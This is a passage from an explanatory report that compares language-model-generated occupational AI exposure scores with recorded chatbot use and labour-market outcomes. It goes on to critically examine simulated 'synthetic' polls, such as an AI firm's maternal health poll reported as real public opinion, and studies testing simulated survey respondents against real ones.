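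Requiring a single label can turn a slight difference between two models' probabilities into a large difference between their scores. Suppose one model gives a task a 40% probability of being unexposed, 35% of being exposed with extra software and 25% of being directly exposed. Another model reverses the first two figures. If direct exposure counts as 1 and exposure with extra software as 0.5, their scores are 0.425 and 0.45. If each model returns only its most likely label, the scores become 0 and 0.5.

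Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's rubric avoids much of this by averaging eight ratings, and its opening question is easier to answer than the question of whether AI could halve the time a task takes. A stricter comparison would have the same models apply both rubrics to the same tasks and report the models' agreement on office work separately.

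## Exposure scores compared with recorded AI use and employment

Comparing models' exposure scores with one another can't reveal an error the models share, so researchers have compared the scores with records of what people ask AI assistants to do and with statistics on jobs, hours and pay. The scores predict fairly well which kinds of work people use AI for. It is much less clear whether they predict anything about employment, because highly exposed jobs differ from other jobs in ways unrelated to AI.

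### A measure built from Claude conversations

Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, introduced a measure called observed exposure in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). They start from the task labels in *GPTs are GPTs* (1 for direct exposure, 0.5 for exposure with extra software, 0 for none). They then check whether the task appears often enough in work-related conversations with Claude. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, give the threshold as 100 queries. A task with a label above 0 and enough recorded use gets this score:

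task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × share of its use that is automated

Use is automated when people hand the task over to Claude instead of working through it together. Every other task scores 0. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by time. (The time weights came from a language model too, as Mouchel and colleagues point out, though Steele and Cruz report that they made little difference.)

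Here is an invented office job with four tasks that take equal time:

| Task | 2023 label | Recorded use of Claude | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters | 1 | Enough, 60% automated | 0.8 |
| Reconcile accounts | 0.5 | Enough, none automated | 0.5 |
| Authorise refunds | 1 | Too little | 0 |
| Settle disputes between staff | 0 | Enough, 60% automated | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.63** | | **0.33** |

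Massenkoff and McCrory found that 97% of Claude use fell on tasks with a 2023 label of 0.5 or 1. Steele and Cruz report that about 44% of all tasks have a label of 0, so if use were spread evenly over the task list, only about 56% would fall on the exposed tasks. The 2023 labels therefore contain information about where people use AI. But much of that information is easy to get right, because a chatbot clearly can't do physical tasks such as pouring concrete.

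### Why low use doesn't refute a high score

The levels match much less closely. In computer and mathematical jobs, the 2023 labels imply that AI could speed up 94% of tasks, but recorded use of Claude covered only 33%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, worked in jobs with no coverage.

Legal limits, missing software links and the need for a person to check the result can all keep people from using AI for a task it could do, so the 2023 scores aren't necessarily three times too high. For example, authorising drug refills and giving pharmacies prescription information is a task with the top label. Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it, but they think the label is probably correct. Some workers also use another company's assistant, which Anthropic can't observe.

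Heavy use of AI for a task that a rater labelled as unexposed would be better evidence of an error, at least if the results were good. Observed exposure excludes this evidence. For example, people often use Claude to help settle disputes, but the task still scores 0 in the table because its 2023 label is 0. The formula therefore guarantees some agreement between this measure and the 2023 scores and, to a lesser extent, any new scores that share most of those zeros. A fairer test would use the number of conversations about each task, before the 2023 labels enter the calculation.

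Even the raw counts describe Claude's users, not the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use, but 3.4% of American employment. Food preparation occupations account for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. A low score for cooks may therefore partly reflect who subscribes to Claude.

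Yin and Ogut built ten versions of an exposure score, keeping the 2023 task ratings fixed and changing only the source of the usage data. They then estimated how each version related to employment in a survey covering 13.1 million person-years. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points using the latest. Switching from consumer to business conversations reversed the sign of the estimate. When the researchers replaced the platform's mix of occupations with that of the workforce, the Claude-based estimate became indistinguishable from zero. An estimate based on Microsoft Copilot, whose users look more like the workforce, shrank by less than half and remained significant.

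The same correction weakens one of Massenkoff and McCrory's main arguments for their measure. They found that for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 percentage points less job growth from 2024 to 2034. The 2023 scores alone have no such relationship. Yin and Ogut's reweighting removes 45% of the association. The projections are also forecasts by government analysts, so matching them shows agreement with experts rather than with actual changes in employment.

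### What the Copilot conversations add

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft built a usage measure without the 2023 labels, which makes it a better check on them. They took about 100,000 American conversations with the free Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024, plus another 100,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. They had GPT-4o match each conversation to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, once for what the user wanted and once for what the AI did. For example, if someone trying to repair a machine gets an explanation, the user's activity is repair and the AI's is teaching. In 40% of conversations, the two lists had no activity in common.

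They calculated a score for each side and averaged the two:

score = sum over activities of (covered × completion rate × scope × weight)

"Covered" is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of use, and 0 otherwise. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the AI finished the task. Scope is the share of conversations in which the AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight reflects the activity's importance to the occupation. A covered activity with a completion rate of 80%, a scope of 50% and a weight of 0.1 adds 0.04 to the score.

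The resulting scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 scores, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. This is decent support for the 2023 ranking, though part of the correlation must come from the difference between desk work and manual work. Tomlinson and colleagues think the 2023 scores were too low for some information work, such as proofreading and software development. They also found almost no relationship between their own scores and pay (a correlation of 0.13).

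Their data can't be used to check the level of exposure. They chose the 0.05% cut-off to minimize the number of occupations with all or none of their activities covered, and a different cut-off would change every score. They say that comparisons between occupations are more meaningful than the absolute numbers.

The Copilot scores are independent of the 2023 ratings, but they still depend on a language model's judgement, because GPT-4o did the sorting. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's labels matched people's at about 0.40, while people matched one another at about 0.51. People found it even harder to judge whether the AI had completed the task. In a later test on other conversations, two people agreed on this at only 0.25.

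### Giving the model something to read

Mouchel and colleagues tested whether giving a model evidence would bring its scores closer to recorded use. They used Qwen3, Ministral and Gemma 4, which anyone can download. Each model rated the full list of tasks with only the rubric, and again with up to six passages drawn from 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts. The second prompt also included survey data about the job, such as how often it requires face-to-face discussion.

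When the models had only the rubric, their scores were far above recorded Claude use in many industries. Updating the rubric for 2026 didn't fix this and widened the gap in some industries. When the models also had the evidence, their scores came down, and the correlation with observed exposure rose by 3.5% for Gemma, 4% for Qwen and 9.2% for Ministral. These gains are small. If the figures are relative increases, the largest would raise a correlation of 0.60 to only about 0.66. The labels built into observed exposure can't explain the gains, because the correlation with the 2023 scores fell slightly.

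Scores from a model given news articles may also be closer to recorded use because journalists write most about work in which people already use AI. The articles may add more information about adoption than about capability, which would bring the scores closer to recorded use without making them a better measure of what AI could do. Mouchel and colleagues interpret the gap between ungrounded scores and use as a sign that models report time savings that don't exist. But they also argue that slow adoption can hide capability, so the gap alone doesn't establish this.

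Their test with human judges is better evidence. Five people compared the two labels for each of 200 tasks on which the prompts had produced different labels, without knowing which prompt had produced which. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases and the other in 24.3%. The judges were the researchers and members of their group, and they agreed with one another only moderately (0.36).

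The second prompt also made the labels far more stable when the temperature changed, but the news and research passages probably explain only part of the improvement. About 40% of occupations had no relevant passage for any of their tasks. If labels in those occupations had stayed as unstable as before, they alone would have kept the share of changed labels at roughly 8% (0.4 × 20%), but the actual share was under 1.6%. The job descriptions, and perhaps the instruction to break each task into smaller steps, must have caused much of the improvement.

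For some jobs, the correction seems to go too far:

| Occupation | Observed exposure | 2023 score | Scores with evidence, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | 95.0% | 78.1–88.7% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | 89.3% | 39.4–51.5% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 57.2% | 46.2% | 67.3–76.9% |
| Wholesale sales representatives | 62.8% | 62.1% | 29.6–36.7% |

A capability score below recorded use is harder to justify than one above it, because people are evidently using AI for the work. Part of the shortfall comes from how the two measures are scored. A task that needs extra software can score at most 0.5 for capability, but up to 1 for use if firms have automated it. These occupations also come from a list of the ten with the most recorded use, where shortfalls are most likely. Even so, halving the score for sales representatives moved it further from recorded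 use.

### Jobs, hours and pay

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, report the strongest link between model-made exposure scores and employment. They asked models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what percentage of each O\*NET task AI could perform at five stages of development, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to agents that work alone. They then compared the change in each occupation's exposure with changes in employment data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate, between October 2022–March 2023 and October 2024–March 2025.

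As Lund and colleagues summarise the results, a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. It was also associated with 0.31 fewer hours a week in the main job and a 0.93-point drop in the share of people working full-time.

The employment figure is hard to believe as an effect of AI. Dominski and Lee's models rate customer service representatives at about 50% exposure with early chatbots and over 80% with reasoning models. If the relationship is linear, that 30-point increase implies a fall in employment of 17 to 26 points in two years, compared with a job whose exposure didn't change. The survey also samples households to represent the country rather than each occupation, so its employment counts for single occupations are noisy. Dominski and Lee left out occupations with few respondents and got similar results with different cut-offs.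 That reduces the noise, but it doesn't correct for anything other than AI that reduced employment in exposed jobs in those years.

Massenkoff and McCrory used the same survey and found no clear effect on unemployment. They compared workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs with workers in jobs with no observed exposure, and estimated that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. They did find that workers aged 22 to 25 became 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation after ChatGPT's release. This fall was barely statistically significant, and they found none among older workers.

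Another approach is to ask whether the scores predict who loses a job, whatever the reason. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, collected monthly records of unemployment benefit claims from every US state for 2010 to 2020. They defined an occupation's risk as:

unemployment risk = people claiming benefits / (people claiming benefits + people employed)

No single score explained much of the variation across occupations, states and months. The best, a 2016 measure of automation risk, explained 10.7%. A model that combined twelve scores, covering robots and ordinary software as well as AI, explained 29.8%. Adding the scores to a baseline model with education, skills, state and season raised the explained share from 57.4% to 75.5%.

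The three researchers treat this as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but the design gives only weak support for that conclusion. The claims data cover just 22 broad occupational groups, and each group has twelve scores that stay the same throughout the decade, so the scores nearly identify the group. A regression can therefore fit differences between groups that long predate concern about AI, such as construction workers claiming benefits more often than managers. Testing the model on held-out data doesn't rule this out if the same groups appear in both the training and test data.

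The data also end two years before ChatGPT's release. In the combined model, higher exposure to language models was associated with lower unemployment risk. Later chatbots can't have caused this, but it is a useful baseline because it shows that exposed workers already had safer jobs.

A Danish study provides a more direct test because it recorded which workers used AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, such as accounting, software development and customer support, at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared changes over time. The 2025 version found no significant effect on either in any occupation and ruled out average effects above 1%, according to a report quoted by FlowingData (2025).

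The finding has held up as adoption has grown. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that most employers in these occupations have chatbot initiatives and that workers see productivity benefits. But it still finds no effect on earnings or hours, and rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. The current summary of the Danish research adds that the result holds for heavy users, workers who report large gains, and early-career jobs. Employers have nonetheless added tasks such as overseeing AI output, and some users have moved into better-paid occupations. The University of Chicago's summary describes this group as too small to shift average earnings.

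These results conflict with Dominski and Lee's over the size of the fall in employment, but not clearly over hours. A fall of 0.31 hours is only about 0.8% of a 40-hour week, which is within the Danish study's margin of error. The Danish study also tests AI's effects rather than the accuracy of the exposure scores. Humlum and Vestergaard used exposure only to choose occupations, so they can't tell whether jobs with higher scores change more than jobs with lower scores.

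### Interest rates, remote work and thinking for a living

If exposed jobs have done worse since 2022, something other than AI may be responsible. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) extended the benefit-claims data to October 2025 and found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The risk then levelled off. This timing fits the rise in US interest rates much better than it fits ChatGPT's launch. When the model leaves out interest rates, exposure appears to have a large and highly significant effect after the launch, but that effect is no longer significant once the model lets exposed jobs respond differently to interest rates. A study like Dominski and Lee's, which compares late 2022 with late 2024, can't separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates.

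Remote work, which also complicated the British vacancy results, is another candidate. Steele and Cruz describe a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler of job postings and new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Lambert and Schindler conclude that remote work explains the fall in entry-level employment better than AI does, perhaps because juniors are more expensive to train at a distance. In their data, the jobs that people can do remotely and the jobs that AI could do have a correlation of 0.7. An invented example shows how this can mislead:

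| | Share of high-exposure jobs | Share of low-exposure jobs | Change in hiring, high exposure | Change in hiring, low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 80% | 20% | −12% | −11% |
| On-site | 20% | 80% | −2% | −1% |
| **All jobs** | | | **−10%** | **−3%** |

Hiring fell by 7 points more in exposed jobs than in other jobs, but by only 1 point more among jobs with the same working arrangements. Most of the gap comes from remote work.

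Adjusting for remote work is the obvious remedy, but it makes the estimates less precise. With a correlation of 0.7 between exposure and remote work, the standard error on exposure grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.7²), or 1.4, so a study needs about twice as much data for the same precision. The adjustment could also remove some of AI's real effect. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Schubert, which found that firms that shifted further towards remote work later mentioned AI more often in their job postings. Writing down tasks for people at home may make it easier to hand those tasks to software.

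The best evidence against the remote-work explanation is an August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, summarised by Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues. It uses payroll records to estimate that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations is about 19% below where it would otherwise be. The gap remains after adjusting for interest rates and remote work and after excluding technology firms. It shrinks after controlling for education, which suggests that at least part of it reflects a bad market for new graduates in general, and its cause is still unclear.

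In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai (2026) argues that the scores mostly measure how much thinking a job involves. Across 773 occupations, GPT-4's 2023 scores have a correlation of 0.70 with an index of cognitive ability and −0.83 with an index of manual ability. AIOE, an older score based on crowdsourced ratings, correlates even more strongly with both indices. More exposed jobs pay better, but when Rai controls for cognitive content, they pay less on both scores.

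Language models process text, so a correct score should be higher for analysts than for roofers, and a high correlation with cognitive work isn't a flaw in itself. But the score should also add information about AI beyond what a job's cognitive content already provides. The reversal on pay suggests that researchers can easily mistake cognitive content for exposure to AI. It also means that agreement between GPT-4's scores and AIOE (0.86) is weak evidence that either is right, particularly since both draw on O\*NET, as *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* notes.

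Rai finds that a score based on the text of AI patents doesn't have this problem, because its correlation with cognitive content is only 0.13. But random numbers would also have a low correlation with cognitive content, and the patent score is unrelated to the other two scores. Rai acknowledges that nobody has shown what the patent score measures.

### What a score would have to predict

Employment is a poor first test of an exposure score. The 2023 rubric scores tasks on time savings, so if the scores are right, people with AI should save more time on high-scoring tasks than on low-scoring ones. Researchers can test that by timing people on a random sample of tasks. Faster work may lead an employer to cut jobs, add jobs or change nothing, so the Danish results are compatible with scores that are entirely correct about time savings.

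Using a score to predict job losses requires stronger evidence. The analyst should publish the score and the predicted direction before the outcomes are known, because someone who can choose among a dozen scores afterwards will usually find one that fits. The score should also improve on a forecast that already uses remote work, cognitive content, education, sensitivity to interest rates and the occupation's earlier trend. In practice, this means predicting differences between similar jobs, such as which of two equally remote, equally well-educated office jobs will shrink. Correctly predicting that programmers and bricklayers will fare differently is much weaker evidence, because many things other than AI could cause that difference.

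The effect should also appear among employers that adopt AI, after they adopt it, but data on adoption can be hard to interpret. Steele and Cruz describe a study of nearly 22,000 firms in which those that spent most on AI per employee grew their headcount by 10.2% over two years. They doubt that such modest spending caused so much growth, and firms that are already expanding may buy more software. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues call for records that link workers, firms and actual AI use. Denmark has such records, but its surveys cover 11 exposed occupations. Extending them to jobs with middling and low exposure scores would let researchers test whether a higher score goes with a larger effect.

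## A simulated poll reported as public opinion

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers to find out how chatbots had changed work in Denmark. Several companies now sell survey results without questioning anyone, using language models to simulate the respondents. In March 2026, a news site reported one such result as ordinary public opinion.

Heartland Forward, a think tank in Bentonville, Arkansas, was launching a campaign to halve US maternal mortality within five years and had commissioned a poll from Aaru, an AI start-up. Aaru put the questions to computer agents, not people. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), a short summary of the results, reports that 88% of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem, 43.6% know that the US rate is higher than in peer nations and 78.8% support more federal funding to reduce it.

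Axios covered the launch on 19 March and reported new findings by Aaru that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The story, *Olivia Walton* (2026), didn't originally explain what Aaru does. An editor's note now identifies Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm", but the corrected sentence still describes what "a majority of people" trust. The majorities are also slim, at 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses, so an error of three points would erase them. On 31 March, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) attributed the 88% figure to the think tank but again didn't mention the simulation.

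### What the summary claims and omits

Heartland Forward did disclose the method in a note at the end of its summary. The note says Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data". It calls Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate" and claims that, unlike traditional polling, the approach is free of bias, respondent fatigue and interviewer effects. A simulation does avoid respondent fatigue, but it can still be biased. *How a simulation works*, Aaru's description of its own method, lists bias in the source data among the model's limits.

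The summary doesn't give the exact number of agents, the dates, the wording of the questions, the language models, the prompts or any test of accuracy on these questions. Aaru promises in its description to compare each project with the available evidence, with any gaps reported "rather than being folded into a general claim of accuracy", but Heartland Forward gave its readers only a general claim.

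A conventional poll summary reports much more. For example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W24* (2025), on what Americans know about pregnancy, gives the question wording, dates, sample size, margin of error and the share of people who were unsure. In April 2025, 60% weren't sure whether medical professionals recommend the measles vaccine during pregnancy. Heartland Forward doesn't separate people who are unsure about US maternal mortality from people who are wrong about it, though a campaign might need to address them differently.

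The published results also don't support the press release's claim of a "massive, bipartisan groundswell of support" (Heartland Forward, 2026), because neither document gives any results by party. The release lists the traits that defined the audience segments (geography, race, gender, insurance and education), and party isn't among them.

### How to make a simulated respondent

Aaru first models how traits such as age and job occur together in the population, using public records and licensed data such as anonymized purchases. It then draws each agent's complete profile from that model. Drawing each trait separately from national totals can misstate how many people have a given combination of traits. For example, if 20% of adults are over 65 and 60% of adults work, separate draws would make 12% of the agents working people over 65. If only a fifth of people over 65 work, the correct share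 is 4%.

Next, the analyst turns each profile into a persona prompt, such as an instruction to answer as a 34-year-old shop worker in rural Arkansas who has two children and is on Medicaid. Silver Bulletin, election forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, calls this the simplest version of the method. Aaru also gives its agents news that such a person would probably read, and a competitor, Electric Twin, adds its clients' data about the audience. Harvard's Ash Center has published an argument that current news lets agents overcome the limits of old training data.

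The model then generates an answer to the question the same way it generates an exposure label, so agents with identical prompts can give different answers.

Finally, the analyst weights the answers and calculates a percentage. Heartland Forward reports that 67.7% of rural respondents had experienced pregnancy complications or were close to someone who had, over 11 points more than elsewhere. Suppose the figure elsewhere was 56.5%. Suppose also that rural agents made up 40% of the sample, but rural people make up 20% of the population. The unweighted result would be 0.4 × 67.7 + 0.6 × 56.5, or 61.0%. Counting each rural agent as half a person and each other agent as 1.33 people would lower it to 58.7%.

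Aaru reports that it also trains its system on observed outcomes for individuals and populations, so its product is more elaborate than a chatbot with a list of personas, but the output is still a prediction of what people would answer.

### Why 10,000 agents don't give a one-point margin

In its online demonstration, Aaru assigns 10,000 agents to each audience. That is about ten times the size of a typical national poll, and the standard formula for sampling error makes the result look very precise:

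margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. When p is 50%, the margin is 3.1 points for 1,000 respondents and 1.0 for 10,000. The formula works for a poll because each respondent is a random draw from the public. Each agent is a draw from the model, so the formula measures how close one run comes to the model's average, which may be far from the public's.

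In the example below, 60% of adults support a policy, but the model's average across all personas is 68%. The last column combines the model's eight-point error with the random error of the run (the square root of the sum of their squares).

| Agents | Margin from the formula | Typical distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.1 points | 9.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 | 8.0 |
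| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 | 8.0 |

With 10,000 agents, the analyst would report a range of about 67% to 69%, which excludes the right answer. If everyone replied, a random sample of 38 real people would typically come as close to the truth as a million agents.

Real samples aren't perfectly random, because many people refuse to take part. Pollsters correct for some of this by weighting, which widens the margin of error. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 1,653 respondents in April 2025, the formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of 2.4 points. The center multiplies the variance by 2.04 to allow for the weighting, so the published margin is 2.4 × √2.04, or 3.4 points. This wider margin still doesn't include errors caused by badly worded questions or by people who refuse because of their opinions. A poll's margin therefore understates total error, but it does describe uncertainty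 about the public.

After the 2024 presidential election, Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink defended the company's forecast as "within margin of error", a term that Silver Bulletin rightly calls meaningless for a sample of AI agents. The forecast itself was more defensible, since three days before the vote it gave Kamala Harris a 50.5% chance of winning, close to the 48.2% from Silver Bulletin's own model.

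### Real polls on similar questions

Pollsters had already put some of Heartland Forward's questions to real people. The Harris Poll's *Second Annual State of Maternal Health Report* (2024) found that 40% of Americans knew the country has one of the highest maternal mortality rates in the developed world. The 2023 edition, reported in Thompson's *American women need more maternity leave, access to pregnancy care* (2023), also found 40%, while 24% gave the wrong answer and the rest gave neither. Research!America's *Statewide Survey on Maternal Mortality in Georgia* (2023) asked about pregnancy complications. Four months after the simulation, the same Heartland Forward campaign commissioned a poll of 1,001 registered voters, described in Axios' *Poll* (2026).

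| Subject | Aaru's agents | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Know that US maternal mortality is comparatively high | 43.6% | 40% (US adults, 2023 and 2024) |
| Had complications or know someone who did | Nearly 60% | 57% (Georgia adults, 2023) |
| The same, rural respondents | 67.7% | 65% (Georgia adults, 2023) |
| See a problem | 88%, "serious problem" | 77%, maternal health "needs to improve" (US voters, July 2026) |

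The first three rows match well, but they are a weak test of prediction. The Harris and Georgia results were public before Aaru ran its simulation, so the models could have learned them in training or found them in the material Aaru supplied. Georgia is also only one state. It is particularly odd to describe the simulated figures on complications as something Americans "report", because the agents have no experience of pregnancy, either their own or a relative's.

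The last row is less favourable to Aaru. The real figure is 11 points lower than the simulated one, and the poll's margin of error was only 3 points. The real figure should be at least as high, since anyone who considers maternal mortality a serious problem would presumably agree that maternal health needs to improve. The gap isn't an exact measure of Aaru's error, because of the different wording and the restriction to registered voters, but it suggests that 88% was too high.

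Another result from the July poll suggests a possible reason. The share of voters who wanted improvement rose from 77% to 86% after they heard some facts, including the number of deaths per 100,000 births. If Aaru's prompts contained similar facts, the agents were answering as informed citizens, but nobody outside the project can check this without the prompts.

In a newer Harris poll of 4,154 adults, conducted in the last week of March 2026, 88% of women said more should be done to make childbirth safer (AJMC, 2026). This percentage matches the simulated figure but does not confirm it, because it covers only women, and wanting safer childbirth is different from calling maternal deaths a serious problem.

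The simulation doesn't seem to have exaggerated support for policies. Its three policies received 75.7% to 79.2% support, while 13 of the 15 proposals put to the real voters each received at least 80%. This comparison is also rough, because the proposals differed.

### The case for simulation

Traditional polls are slow and expensive, and fewer people answer them. The Conversation's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* acknowledges these problems but opposes replacing human respondents. Aaru's best evidence that it can help comes from a test by the consulting firm EY, which had spent six months surveying 3,600 wealthy investors in more than 30 markets. Aaru reproduced the study in a day without seeing the results.

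EY's *How AI simulation accelerates growth in wealth and asset management* advertises a 90% correlation across 53 questions. This is the median rank correlation, which, as with exposure scores, can be high even when the levels are wrong. Aaru also reports an average difference of 7.1 percentage points per question. That level of accuracy is useful to a company choosing between products, but it is poor support for a claim that 52.6% of people trust physicians.

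Aaru argues that where its simulation and the survey differed, the simulation was sometimes more accurate. In the survey, 82% of heirs said they would keep their parents' financial adviser, while the simulation predicted 43%. Industry studies put the share who actually do at 20% to 30%. Aaru calls people "unreliable narrators of their own behavior" and claims to be more accurate than any survey.

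People mispredict their own behaviour, and a model trained on records of what they did could well do better. But Silver Bulletin notes that the report on the test reads like an advertisement and didn't involve a prediction made in advance. Every result could also be counted as a success if the model is called accurate when it agrees with the survey and insightful about what people really do when it disagrees. Only data on behaviour can show whether a disagreement is insight or error, and no such data exist for most questions of opinion. The argument about heirs doesn't help Heartland Forward, because whether Americans consider maternal mortality serious is a question about what they think.

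Ben Warner, co-founder of Electric Twin, describes simulation as an additional tool rather than a replacement for polls. He argues that a well-funded company could still succeed where academics have failed with simple versions. His firm averages predictions from several models and prompts, which should reduce errors specific to one model but not biases the models share.

### The critics, and an aggregator's refusal

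Leif Weatherby, who directs New York University's Digital Theory Lab, and Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, object in a New York Times essay that the findings Axios reported "were made up" (*It's Called Silicon Sampling, and It's Going to Ruin Public Opinion Polling*, 2026). This is too strong if it means the figures were arbitrary, since some are close to real ones. But it is fair in the sense that readers were led to believe people had expressed these opinions, and nobody had. In a passage quoted in Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, Weatherby and Recht also warn that such polls could influence public opinion instead of reporting it. Heartland Forward's press release is a good example, because it presents the simulated support under the heading "A Clear National Mandate".

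Silver objects that cheaper modelling makes original data more valuable. A model may use past patterns to give a reasonable estimate for a voter whom pollsters rarely reach, such as a young Black man who voted for Trump. But if opinion in that group shifts, its estimate won't reflect the change. Giving the agents current news only partly solves this, because the model must still predict how the group will react to the news.

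FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls and forecasts elections, decided not to include simulated polls. In *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), the site accepts that simulations may sometimes come close to real opinion, but argues that a poll has to ask people. It also gives a statistical reason that doesn't depend on this definition. Simulations often share training text, demographic assumptions and earlier polls, so adding them could build the same bias into the average several times. If modelers then used that average to train new simulations, they would create a feedback loop between the polls and the models.

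The site also excludes polls that mix people and agents. The Public Sentiment Institute, for example, added 114 agents to 373 real respondents. Counting the agents as people lowers the simple margin of error from 5.1 points to 4.4, which makes the poll look more precise. But if the agents are off by eight points, they bias the combined result by 1.9 points.

### Earlier simulated polls about AI

Heartland Forward had already used Aaru to measure attitudes to AI. In its 2024 announcement, Heartland Forward promised "hyper-accurate results free from human bias" from at least 500 simulated respondents in each of nine states. Depending on the state, 93% to 99% of them rated government regulation of AI as at least moderately important. Almost none expressed confidence that AI could protect privacy or make unbiased ethical decisions. These near-unanimous results should have raised doubts because,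 as FiftyPlusOne points out, simulated respondents tend to cluster around one answer more than people do.

Gross reported in the Nebraska Examiner that "a vast majority of Americans" felt negatively about AI, but also explained that Aaru generates its respondents from news and social media.

For a second poll in 2025, Heartland Forward announced that Aaru had "surveyed 2,000 respondents" in 20 states, without saying that the respondents were simulated. EY's article confirms that they were. The share who wanted employers to offer AI training had supposedly risen from 56% to 71% in ten months. Among real people, that would be a striking change in opinion. Here it could also come from a new language model, a different prompt or the 11 extra states, and the announcement doesn't give enough detail to tell. Heartland Forward could have asked real people in the same states, as Gallup did for a separate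 2025 survey with the think tank. Gallup questioned 1,474 young people, with a margin of sampling error of 3.7 points.

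## Simulated respondents tested against real ones

Researchers had been comparing simulated respondents with real ones for several years before Heartland Forward published its maternal health poll. *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, gave GPT-3 the profiles of real participants in US election surveys and found that its answers about voting closely matched theirs. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT imitate Americans rating how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated ratings varied less from person to person. The researchers also used regressions to estimate how ratings differed with traits such as age or party. With the simulated data, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human survey, and 32% of these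 had the opposite sign. An analyst using simulated data could therefore report the right average and still be wrong about which kinds of people gave warmer ratings.

### Questions about AI

Few tests of simulated respondents ask about AI itself. The most thorough is *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* by D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026). They used a Eurobarometer survey on AI and work, conducted in all 27 EU countries in spring 2024. They wrote a profile of each respondent that covered age, country, job, exposure to AI at work, political interest and trust in institutions. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then each answered the AI questions in the role of up to 12,583 of these respondents.

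The researchers combined the answers into three scores from 1 to 4, where higher means more favourable to AI. There was one each for general attitudes, AI's effects on working life, and specific uses by employers, such as recruitment, monitoring and automated dismissal. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, on other respondents' real answers.

| | General attitudes | Effects on work | Specific uses at work |
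|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the same people's real scores, language models | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.29 to 0.37 |
| The same, random forest | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Error in the average score, language models | −0.18 to +0.07 | −0.42 to +0.15 | −0.69 to −0.26 |

All four models gave scores that were too negative for specific uses of AI at work. The largest error, Grok's, was about one standard deviation of the real scores. A labour ministry relying on any of these models would have overestimated opposition to AI in the workplace. Any souring of European opinion after the survey, which newer models may have learned from their training text, probably doesn't explain the errors. It would probably have lowered the general scores too, and three of the four models got the average of those nearly right.

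The published figures also imply that predicting the real average score for every person would have produced smaller errors on specific uses than any of the four models did. On the other two scores, only Claude clearly beat this crude method. An analyst without a survey couldn't use the method, because they wouldn't know the real average, but the comparison shows that a detailed profile of each person helps little when the model gets the overall level wrong.

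D'Ecclesiis and colleagues nevertheless call the broader picture "cautiously constructive", with some justification. GPT's average scores for general attitudes and effects on work were within 0.07 of the real ones. Several models also ranked age and education groups in much the same order as the survey did on these two measures. As with job exposure, the models' rankings were more reliable than the values they gave.

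*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports a much worse result on a single question. Morris and Leff asked 2,000 American adults whether workers who are skilled with AI face less risk of losing their jobs, and had GPT-5.2 answer as the same people. The model's estimates of the share choosing each option were off by an average of 29 percentage points. This was among the worst results of the 52 questions they analysed, though one question is weak evidence of how well models simulate answers about AI in general.

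### Verasight's matched samples

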